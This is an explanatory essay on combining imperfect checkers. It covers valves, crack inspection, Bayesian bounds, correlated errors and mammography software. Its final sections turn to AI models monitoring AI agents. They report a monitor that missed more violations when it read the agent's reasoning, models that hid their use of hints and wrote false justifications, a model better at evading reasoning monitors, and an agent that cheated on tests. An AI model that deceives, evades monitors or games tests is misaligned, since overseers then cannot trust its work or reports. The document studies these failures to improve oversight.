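Often nobody knows how frequently a remaining flaw would cause a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield found a bound that doesn't require this. Suppose a flaw causes failures at a rate φ per hour, and engineers repair it the first time it does so. It is still there after t hours of use with probability e^(−φt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is φe^(−φt). A flaw with a very high φ has almost certainly shown itself already, and one with a very low φ rarely matters. The worst case is in between, at φ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). For N flaws, the failure rate λ after t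 hours therefore satisfies

λ ≤ N / (et)

With one flaw expected to remain after review, the expected failure rate after 10,000 hours of use is at most 1/27,183 per hour. Raising the reviewer's recall from zero to 0.80 divides the expected number of remaining flaws by five, which improves the bound as much as five times as many hours of use would. However, the bound is infinite before any use, so it can't help an approver decide whether to connect the first patient. It also counts all failures equally, regardless of how much harm they cause.

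### A safety valve with an imperfect test

A pump design has its flaws from the start, but machines also develop new ones over time. A chemical plant's emergency shutdown valve may stay open for years, but it must close when the pressure gets too high. If it seizes while open, nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and they call the periodic test for such failures a proof test.

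Suppose these failures occur at a rate λ of one per million hours, and the plant tests the valve every τ = 8,760 hours, or once a year. A failure can happen at any point in the year, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. If the test finds every failure, the average probability that the valve won't close when needed is

λτ/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

The standards for such equipment sort safety functions into safety integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, level 2 requires an average failure probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and level 1 requires one between 0.01 and 0.1. The valve meets level 2 because its probability is 0.0044.

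Real tests are rarely this good. For a test to be perfect, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, it would have to take place under the conditions of a real emergency, reveal every failure and cause none, and lead to repairs that leave the valve as good as new. They divide failures into those the test can reveal and those it can't. The share it can reveal is the proof test coverage, c. The other failures stay hidden until an emergency, or until a full overhaul or replacement after T hours, which gives

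average failure probability ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

If the test reveals 90% of failures and the plant keeps the valve for 15 years (131,400 hours) without an overhaul, the first term is 0.0039 and the second is 0.0066. The total is 0.0105, so the valve now meets only level 1. The 10% of failures that the test can't reveal account for 62% of the total, because they stay hidden for years.

The formula treats any failure that one test misses as one that every test will miss. If each yearly test instead had an independent 90% chance of finding any failure, the next year's test would usually find a missed one, and the average would be about 0.0054, even though coverage is 90% in both cases.

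Testing more often therefore does less than one might hope. Monthly tests would reduce the average from 0.0105 to 0.0069, and no schedule could bring it below 0.0066. Overhauling the valve halfway through its life would do about as well as monthly testing, with an average of 0.0072. Control Global's *SIS*, a trade article on testing and reliability, gives a condition for when the untested failures dominate:

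(1 − c) × T ≥ c × τ

At 90% coverage and yearly tests, they dominate once the valve's working life exceeds nine years.

The valve's failure probability also rises over the 15 years, which the overall average doesn't show. The yearly average is 0.0044 in the first year, well inside level 2, but it passes 0.01 in the eighth year and reaches 0.0166 in the last, even though the plant may have a clean test report for every year.

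The result is very sensitive to coverage. At 91% the average would be 0.0099, just inside level 2, but nobody knows the coverage of a real test that precisely. In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, Kriescher (2025) found published estimates from 35% to 90% for the coverage of a test that fully closes a valve while the plant is shut down. The estimates differ partly because some require the valve to seal tightly, while others only require it to stop most of the flow. At 35% coverage, the valve in the example would have an average failure probability of 0.044, ten times the figure for a perfect test. Kriescher also reports that many operators leave coverage out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming 100%.

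The failure rate is uncertain too. The databases Kriescher compared give dangerous failure rates for complete valve assemblies from about 200 to 2,500 per billion hours. The example's rate of 1,000 is in the middle of that range, and the average failure probability is proportional to the failure rate.

A much weaker test can be more useful if a better one follows soon afterwards. In a partial stroke test, operators move the valve perhaps 5% to 20% of the way without stopping the plant. This can show that the valve isn't stuck, but it can't show that the valve would close completely or seal. Suppose such a test reveals 60% of failures and the plant does one every two months, with a perfect full test each year. The same formula, with the full test now in the role of the overhaul, gives

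0.6 × λ × 1,460/2 + 0.4 × λ × 8,760/2 = 0.0022

This is half the figure for yearly testing alone. The partial test misses 40% of failures, but those failures stay hidden for at most a year. Rausand and Lundteigen note that plants can either accept the extra safety or save money by doing full tests less often while keeping the same average risk.

### Cracks that grow

Inspectors have several chances to find a growing crack, and their odds usually improve each time. Aircraft designers rely on this in an approach called damage tolerance. They assume that a part may already contain a crack too small to find, calculate how long it would take to grow until the part breaks, and schedule inspections so that several fall within that time.

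Take the inspection whose detection curve had b₀ = −4 and b₁ = 2 per millimetre. Suppose a crack doubles in length between inspections and the part breaks when the crack reaches 8 mm. Inspectors see it at 1 mm, 2 mm and 4 mm, where the curve gives detection probabilities of 12%, 50% and 98%. (Earlier inspections would almost certainly miss it.) If the three chances are independent, the probability that inspectors miss it every time is

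0.88 × 0.50 × 0.018 = 0.008

If the airline doubles the interval, the chance of missing the crack depends on when the inspections fall. Inspectors may check the part when the crack is 1 mm long and again at 4 mm, and miss it both times in 1.6% of cases. Or they may check it only at 2 mm, because the part breaks as the next inspection comes due, and miss the crack half the time. The airline can't choose between these timings because it doesn't know when the crack started.

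In some parts, a crack missed at one inspection can cause failure before the next. A helicopter rotor blade, for example, goes through so many load cycles that a crack too small to find can grow until the blade breaks within a single flight. Designers therefore give such parts a "safe life", and operators replace them before a crack is likely to form.

The figure of 0.008 depends heavily on independence. Suppose one crack in ten is somewhere the inspector can't see, or is full of water that keeps the dye out, as may have happened on the Delta engine hub. The chance of missing a crack three times is then

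0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107

This is 13 times as high, and it will never fall below 0.1, however many more inspections of the same kind the airline adds. Those cracks are like the failures that the valve's proof test can't reveal.

A detection curve may not show whether this is happening. A 50% chance of detection at 2 mm could mean that every 2 mm crack has an even chance of being found at each inspection. It could also mean that inspectors always find half of such cracks and never find the other half. A trial in which one inspector looks at each crack once would give 50% either way. The organisers need several inspections of the same crack to tell the two apart.

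A second inspection is less likely to catch a missed flaw if the cause of the miss is still there. A tired inspector or a faulty lamp may affect one inspection and not the next, but a crack deep in a hole stays hidden unless it grows into view. Flaws in the pump's design don't grow, so the reviewer learns little from reading the same drawings again. Park and colleagues found that running an AI reviewer again helps somewhat, but much less than independent attempts would.

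### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule needs the chance of a critical flaw before the review, and the reviewer's trial doesn't provide it. Engineers planted the flaws in that trial, so their number doesn't show how many flaws the maker's own designers create.

The obvious source for the prior is the maker's history. If three of its last ten designs are known to have had a critical flaw at this stage, the prior is 30%. But three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the usual 95% range). After a clean report at a recall of 0.80, the chance of a flaw would then be between 1.4% and 27%. This is much wider than the range of 7.9% to 13.8% that came from the doubt about omissions. Three is also a minimum, since some of the other seven designs may have critical flaws that nobody has found.

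Deciding what counts as similar is also difficult with other sources. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) draws on the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Manufacturers also describe products as "proven in use" or at least as good as an existing system. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines how far such claims can support confidence in a system.

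Using an older system's record as the prior for a better one can be dangerously optimistic, even though it seems cautious. Suppose 90% of a maker's old programs were perfect, and the other 10% failed once in every 10 demands. Of its new programs, 90% are perfect and the other 10% fail once in every 1,000 demands. Now a new program passes 100 tests. An assessor using the old record would conclude that the program is almost certainly perfect, since a faulty old program would almost never pass 100 tests, and would put the chance of failure on the next demand at about 3 in 10 million. The correct figure is about 9 in 100,000, or 300 times as high, because the new faulty programs fail so rarely that they usually pass 100 tests.

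### When only part of the prior is defensible

An expert may be willing to defend one statement about a system's reliability, but not a complete set of probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, introduced the method. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. In general, the expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is above y, and here x is 0.01 and y is 0.0005. The worst prior that fits this statement puts all the confidence exactly at y and all the doubt on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

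y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy = 0.0105

Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt. To justify a failure probability of 0.001 in this way, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true value was below 0.0001. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too strict to be practical.

The bound falls quickly with testing, because a system that always fails can't pass a test. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case for the doubtful 1% is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, which is often enough to matter but rare enough to have a fair chance of passing. The bound is then 0.00057, and after 1,000 demands without a failure it is 0.00050. It never falls below the 0.0005 in the expert's original statement, however many tests the system passes, because the expert said nothing about smaller values.

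The bound can go lower if the expert also accepts some chance that the system has no faults. With a 50% chance of perfection and the same 99% confidence, 1,000 demands without a failure reduce the bound to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, formally verified system is perfect than to say how likely a complex one is to have a tiny failure rate.

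Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much extra testing this caution can require. An assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor will defend only three numbers from that same prior, the program needs 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many. Those numbers are the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above that. The extra testing is needed because the assessor no longer assumes how probability is spread within each range.

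If the assessor's upper cut-off had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, a single failure would have made it impossible to support the claim, however much testing followed. Salako and Muhammad defend results like this by arguing that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs and the observations allow.

The same idea gives the pump's approver a simple bound. If the maker can defend a prior of at most 50% and a recall of at least 0.52, the lowest estimate from its trial, then the chance of a critical flaw after a clean first report is at most 0.24/0.74, or 32%. This is much higher than 7.9%, but it needs fewer assumptions. If the maker can't defend any upper limit on the prior below 100%, the bound is also 100% unless recall is perfect.

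Calling these bounds "conservative" can obscure the assumptions they rest on. Bishop and colleagues assume that the tests represent real use and that every failure is noticed. Salako and Muhammad assume that the tests are independent, and cite earlier results showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may be linked. A prior that is the worst case for one question may not be the worst case for another. For example, the bound for the next demand doesn't give a safe bound on surviving the next thousand.

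### Numbers for a design that exists once

A more basic dispute is whether such probabilities mean anything for a unique design. Bishop and colleagues recall that software experts used to reject the idea of software reliability because a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. The usual reply is that nobody knows which inputs cause failures or when they will arrive, so a failure rate still makes sense.

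That reply doesn't explain the 30%. The pump's design either has a critical flaw or doesn't, and observing more patients won't change that. Rushby says the number can be read as a degree of belief, or as the share of flawed designs among all those that comparable engineers might have produced for the same problem with the same amount of checking. Nearly all of those designs are imaginary, so two assessors can choose different sets of designs to compare against and get different priors, and no experiment can settle which is right.

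The objection is most serious for very small probabilities. If the pump's prior should have been 60% instead of 30%, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 23% instead of 7.9%. That error is large, but an approver can allow for it. Aircraft rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per hour of flight, and Rushby calculates that testing software to that level would take 114,000 years. Any such figure for a new system therefore comes almost entirely from beliefs formed before testing, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. The conservative method doesn't avoid this problem. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior will strongly influence the answer for such demanding claims.

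Some people prefer to avoid priors and instead count the doubts that engineers have eliminated. Rushby describes a measure of this kind, named after Francis Bacon, which divides the number of doubts eliminated by the number considered. A case that has eliminated 18 doubts out of 20 scores 0.9, whether the other two are trivial or fatal. Rushby objects that the score doesn't behave like a probability. He would rather put real probabilities on the doubts, though he admits that making this practical would take a lot of research.

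An approver can sometimes rely less on a disputed number. When the UK was licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the software that would shut it down in an emergency was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim than before could be justified for a simpler backup system built without software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the program. After the reactor was licensed, engineers ran many realistic tests on the software, and the results supported one in 1,000 with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had said how confident the assessors were in that figure when they accepted it, or how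 confident they needed to be.

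## Combining checkers that miss the same flaws

Sizewell B had a backup system behind its software, and the pump's maker could similarly add a second reviewer. If half of the real flaws are omissions, one reviewer misses 37.5% of all flaws. An equally good second reviewer would reduce that to 14% if they missed 37.5% of the flaws that got past the first. They will probably miss a larger share, because the flaws that get past one reviewer tend to be the hard ones.

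### Hard flaws and easy flaws

Suppose a design has 144 omissions and 144 other errors. (No pump has that many, but the numbers divide evenly.) Two reviewers read it separately, and each misses two thirds of omissions and one twelfth of other errors, as in the trial. On average the results are:

| | Present | Missed by the first reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 144 | 96 | 64 |
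| Other errors | 144 | 12 | 1 |
| All flaws | 288 | 108 | 65 |

Together, the two reviewers miss 65 of the 288 flaws, or 23%. The first reviewer misses 108 flaws, 96 of which are omissions. The second reviewer is worst at catching omissions, so it misses 60% of those 108.

To put this generally, let θ be the chance that a reviewer of this kind misses a particular flaw. If two such reviewers work separately, the chance that both miss that flaw is θ². Averaging over all the flaws gives

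P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

For the pump, this is 0.141 + 0.085 = 0.226. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives only the 0.141. For two checkers that are alike, multiplication is always too optimistic unless every flaw is equally hard to find, because only then is the variance zero. Eckhardt and Lee published this model in 1985 for programs that fail on some inputs. It applies even if the reviewers don't influence each other, because the same differences in difficulty that spoil capture-recapture estimates will still make them miss the same flaws.

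Even 23% is optimistic, because it depends on all omissions being equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that reviewers of this kind always spot a third of the omissions and never spot the rest, and that other errors also split into ones they always spot and ones they never do. Then the second reviewer finds nothing new, and the joint miss rate stays at 37.5%. If all omissions are equally hard to spot, it takes three reviewers to bring the rate down to 15%, which is about what multiplying the miss rates gives for two.

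A different kind of reviewer can do much better. For reviewers A and B with different strengths, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if B is good at finding the kinds of flaws that A tends to miss. Suppose B specialises in hazards and misses a third of omissions but three quarters of other errors. B misses 54% of flaws overall, so it is the worse reviewer on its own. A maker who chose the second reviewer by overall score would therefore choose a copy of A over B, but A and B together miss 32 omissions and 9 other errors, or 14% of all flaws, compared with 23% for A and its copy.

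The maker can measure the joint miss rate by giving both reviewers the same planted flaws and counting those that both miss. In the 60-flaw trial, two reviewers like the original would both miss about 6 flaws, compared with 2.4 if their misses were independent. That would be good evidence that they share weaknesses, but 6 out of 60 is compatible with a joint miss rate from 4% to 21%.

All of this assumes that the maker acts on a flaw if either reviewer reports it, which can also increase false alarms. At the lower threshold, where each reviewer flags 15% of sound steps, a pair would flag between 15% and 30%. To reduce false alarms, the maker might act only on flaws that both reviewers report. Two copies of the original reviewer would then miss 52% of flaws (0.375 + 0.375 − 0.226), compared with 37.5% for one copy.

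### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence used programs instead of reviewers. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping that when one version fails the others won't. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

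Of the 27 programs, 23, including six that never failed, gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, but others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs, so comparing the code for shared bugs wouldn't have revealed the whole problem.

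The published counts also show how much a second version helps. The average version failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If versions failed independently, the second figure would be less than one. When either version can prevent the accident, the pair is about 50 times as reliable as a single version. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the failure rates would have given a figure well over 1,000.

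The programmers were students and the acceptance test was light by the standards of safety-critical work, so the exact figures may not carry over to industry. Still, Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, draw a similar lesson from the wider record and accept that diversity works on average. They knew of no critical failure in the parts of Airbus flight controls that use diverse software, despite massive use. But neither the experiments nor the Airbus record provides a figure for one particular system, because nobody knows that system's covariance.

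### Dependence between people

Nuclear engineers needed such a figure for human errors and settled for a rule of thumb. It is part of THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst first estimates N, the chance that a person would fail at a task considered alone. The analyst then judges how much the task depends on an earlier one, based on factors such as who does the two tasks and how close they are in time and place. Each level of dependence has a formula for the chance of failing at the second task, given a failure at the first.

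| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | Both miss, if each alone misses 20% | Both miss, if each alone misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 4.0% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 6.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 12% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 20% | 1% |

If two engineers each miss 20% of flaws and their checks have high dependence, the second misses (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%, of the flaws the first missed. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of all flaws.

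Dependence matters more when the checkers are good. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, low dependence hardly changes their combined miss rate, but if they each miss 1%, it makes the combined rate six times what independence predicts. However good the second reviewer is, a second check can divide the miss rate by at most 20 with low dependence, 7 with moderate dependence and 2 with high dependence.

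Swain and Guttmann chose these constants by judgement, so the formulas give a disciplined guess rather than a measurement. The questions about people and places can also miss the dependence that the difficulty model describes. An analyst would probably assign zero or low dependence to two reviewers who work for different companies and never meet. But the pump's two reviewers, who each miss 37.5% of flaws overall, each miss 60% of the flaws the other misses. That is between the 46% that THERP's formulas give for moderate dependence and the 69% they give for high dependence, even though the two reviewers are strangers.

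### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement that lets an assessor multiply two probabilities without knowing the covariance. It came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, where either the main protection system or a simpler backup can shut down the reactor. Nobody could plausibly claim that the main system's roughly 100,000 lines of code contain no faults, but an assessor might give the backup a good chance of having no design faults.

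Suppose the pump has the same arrangement. Channel A is the main software, which sets the motor speed and gets it dangerously wrong in one infusion out of 10,000. Channel B is a small separate circuit that stops the motor if it turns too fast. After thorough analysis, engineers put the chance that B's design contains any dangerous fault at 2%. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel like B "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail dangerously however long it ran. They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.

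The pump gives an overdose only if both channels fail in the same infusion, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(overdose) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

which is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two overdoses per million infusions.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because one is the chance that A fails on an infusion and the other is the chance that B is imperfect. If the claim for B had been a failure rate, A's failure would suggest that the infusion was difficult, and so that B was more likely to fail too. But B was perfect or imperfect before the infusion began, and a difficult infusion can't change that. Difficulty could still affect how often an imperfect B fails, but the calculation already uses the worst case for that.

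"Perfect" also has to mean more than "proved correct". A proof raises the assessor's confidence that B is perfect, but the 2% has to include the chance that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a test or an analysis ever finds a fault in B, the whole channel must be replaced, not just repaired.

The assessor's own uncertainty can also reintroduce dependence. Suppose the assessor thinks the maker's engineers are equally likely to be careful or careless. This works like the difficulty model, with engineers in place of flaws. With careful engineers, A would fail in 2 infusions out of 100,000 and B would have a 0.4% chance of being imperfect. With careless ones, the figures would be 18 out of 100,000 and 3.6%. The averages are still 0.0001 and 2%, but the average of the products is 3.3 per million instead of 2.

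Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a fault common to both channels, such as a shared part or a misunderstood requirement. They suggest giving this possibility its own probability, C, and assuming that the system certainly fails if such a fault exists:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They think C could plausibly be as low as one in 10 million for a system like this, but propose using one in 100,000, in line with the limit UK guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults in nuclear systems. For the pump, that gives 10 + 2 = 12 overdoses per million infusions. Five sixths of the risk now comes from C, so perfecting channel B would remove only the other sixth.

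In the pump example, C should include the drug flowing under gravity, because both channels control only the motor and neither can stop that flow. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in the data on the angle of the airflow. That software had no diverse backup. Diverse channels later in the system don't help if they all receive the same bad data.

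The argument can be adapted to checkers. If a reviewer misses 20% of invalid proof steps, and the kernel of a proof assistant has a 1% chance of containing any bug that lets one through, an invalid step gets past both at most 0.2% of the time, even if the kernel's bugs coincide with the reviewer's weaknesses. This works only for invalid steps. Nobody can credibly claim that their checker finds every missing hazard, so for omissions the maker still has to measure how often its checkers fail together.

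### Reading mammograms with a computer

Two checkers are even harder to treat as independent when one sees the other's results. Some of the best evidence on this comes from breast screening, where American clinics began using software in the late 1990s to mark suspicious spots on mammograms, a practice called computer-aided detection. Radiologists were supposed to read the images first, then look at the marks, and never drop a finding just because the software hadn't marked it. Used this way, the software could only add detections.

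In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested what happens when the software is wrong. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks. Thirty of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had handled incorrectly. Another 19 readers examined the same images without the marks and found more of the cancers, with the largest difference for those the software had got wrong. The lack of a mark had apparently reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious.

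That test contained far more software errors than a clinic would see. Clinical results were milder but still disappointing. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. With the software, the share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, though the increase could have been chance. The share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists who worked both ways detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

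An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms with and without computer support. The software raised the recall of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers, but lowered the recall of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on the difficult cancers. The second result rests on only six readers and 15 cancers, but a loss of recall matters most to a screening programme when it affects the best readers and the difficult cancers.

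Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

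Newer software has done much better in practice. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of them, instead of the usual two. Screening with AI caught about 81% of cancers, compared with 74% for standard screening, without increasing false alarms. The trial compared whole screening processes, so it can't show whether individual radiologists looked less carefully at unmarked areas. If they did, the benefits of better software and a better division of work outweighed the harm.

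A maker who gives its engineers such a tool can calculate the combined miss rate as

share marked × share of marks dismissed + share unmarked × share of unmarked flaws missed

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer working alone misses 30% of flaws. A tool marks 80% of flaws, and the engineer wrongly dismisses 5% of those marks. If the engineer still misses 30% of the unmarked flaws, the pair misses 10% of all flaws (0.04 + 0.06). If the engineer relaxes and misses 70% of the unmarked flaws, the pair misses 18%, and if the engineer stops looking for unmarked flaws, it misses 24%. Multiplying the miss rates from separate trials of the engineer and the tool would give an estimate of 6% (0.3 × 0.2). Only a trial of the two together, including enough flaws that the tool fails to mark, would show which of the other three rates is right.

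### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI models learn from much the same text, so the same things may be difficult for them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different companies.

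This matters most when one model checks another's work. If both would make the same mistake on a step, the checker won't flag it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for how capable those models were.

Buying the checker from another company therefore helps less than it seems to. In Sion and April's web-service trial, a verifier from another company did no better than the builder's own tests. A shared source can also mislead both models, as the code comment did in Hu and colleagues' example.

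### A monitor that did worse with more to read

Developers now rely on such pairs for security. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who work with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), report that language models now commonly monitor AI agents by reading their actions, their written reasoning, or both. They also report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

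The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports on an AISI test, made public in November 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. When the monitor saw only the agent's actions, it missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. Showing it the agent's full written reasoning as well raised the miss rate to 51%.

The obvious explanation for the drop is that the agent's reasoning made its violations look less suspicious to the monitor. An agent that explains why it needs a password may look less alarming than one that just takes it. Exame describes earlier work that gives this explanation some support. In 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about test answers and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. When researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched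 the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for their choices. But the monitor may also have missed the violation because it had much more text to read. According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, doesn't explain the drop.

Exame adds that the card also omits the number of records. If both conditions used the same records, there must have been at least 37 for the percentages to round to 19 and 51. With 37 independent records, chance would be unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 53 percentage points. The range would be wider if many of the records came from a few scenarios. Exame's account also gives no false alarm rates for the comparison. A monitor that misses more violations may also raise fewer false alarms, in which case part of the change would amount to a higher threshold.

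The result comes from one simulation and doesn't show that reading an agent's reasoning generally makes monitors worse. Exame mentions experiments, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, in which monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. AISI's test also used the older model, GPT-6 Astra, as the agent. OpenAI's summary of the system card, quoted by thezvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so the newer model might be harder to catch.

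AISI warned that failures could be correlated, since models from one family may have similar blind spots. The comparison is consistent with that but can't demonstrate it, because the monitor and the agent were both OpenAI models in both conditions. To demonstrate it, a monitor from another company would have to read the same records. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

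A developer could run one copy of the monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning together, and investigate if either raises an alarm. If the two copies failed independently, both would miss 9.7% of violations (0.19 × 0.51). If the copy with the reasoning missed everything that the other one missed, both would miss 19%, and adding the copy with the reasoning would only add cost and false alarms. AISI could find out which figure is closer by counting the records that the monitor missed both times.

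## When work is selected or trained to pass the checker

The miss rates so far are for work that nobody had shaped to suit the checker. In everyday use, a maker acts on the checker's verdicts. It may discard a design that fails and try another, repair only the flaws the checker lists, or train an AI model to produce designs that pass. Each of these leads to more clean reports, but flaws the checker can't see may survive, and a miss rate that was correct in the trial can then be badly misleading.

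### Trying again until something passes

Suppose an AI model writes pump designs and the maker's reviewer misses 37.5% of flaws, as it does when half of them are omissions. If 30% of the model's designs have a critical flaw, Bayes' rule again puts the flawed share of accepted designs at 13.8%. On a harder problem, 95% of the model's designs might be flawed, and the share is then

0.95 × 0.375 / (0.95 × 0.375 + 0.05) = 0.356 / 0.406 = 88%

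The reviewer is as good as before, but the model now produces so few sound designs that most designs the reviewer passes are flawed.

Retrying hides how often the reviewer rejects the model's designs. If the maker tried the model once on the hard problem, the reviewer would reject the design 59% of the time, which might prompt somebody to ask whether the model was up to the job. With ten fresh attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 99.5% (1 − 0.594^10). The maker can then report a pass for a design that is probably flawed.

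The problems that need retries are also harder on average. Suppose 90% of the maker's design problems are easy, with 30% of attempts flawed, and 10% are hard, with 95% of attempts flawed. Most of the easy problems pass on the first or second attempt, so the hard ones make up a growing share of those left.

| Attempt on which a design passes | Share of those designs that are flawed |
|---|---|
| First | 18% |
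| Second | 25% |
| Third | 40% |
| Fourth | 61% |
| Fifth | 76% |

The maker can use the table to decide when to stop. If the maker gains 1 from accepting a sound design and loses c from accepting a flawed one, another attempt is worthwhile only if the flawed share at that attempt is below 1/(1 + c). When c is 1, the limit is 50% and the maker should stop after three attempts. When c is 4, the limit is 20% and the maker should stop after one. If c is above about 4.6, as it surely is for a pump that could kill someone, the maker shouldn't use this model with this reviewer at all.

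In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in code. They had language models write solutions to small programming problems until one passed the standard tests, then ran the accepted solutions on a much larger set of hidden tests. One problem was to pick out the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the standard tests didn't catch because they contained only whole numbers.

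Solutions that passed the checker after more attempts were more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computing time was not counted. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. But the result varied between models. When the penalty was small, some models could usefully make many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

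Retrying also has a ceiling: however many times a model retries, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. If a stronger model is right more often than that on its first attempt, the weaker one can't catch up by retrying. Weaker models in the study also had lower ceilings, because a larger share of their accepted solutions were wrong. The models tested are now old, and the study's tests never rejected a correct solution, which real checkers sometimes do. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes passes flawed work.

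A later experiment shows how much a better checker helps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues let a coding agent make up to 32 attempts at a task until a monitor accepted one. The monitor read the agent's written reasoning for signs that it was cheating on the tests. By the middle of its training, the agent cheated so often and so openly that the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts, and the rate of accepted cheating stayed low. Ending with no solution is much safer than accepting one that cheats.

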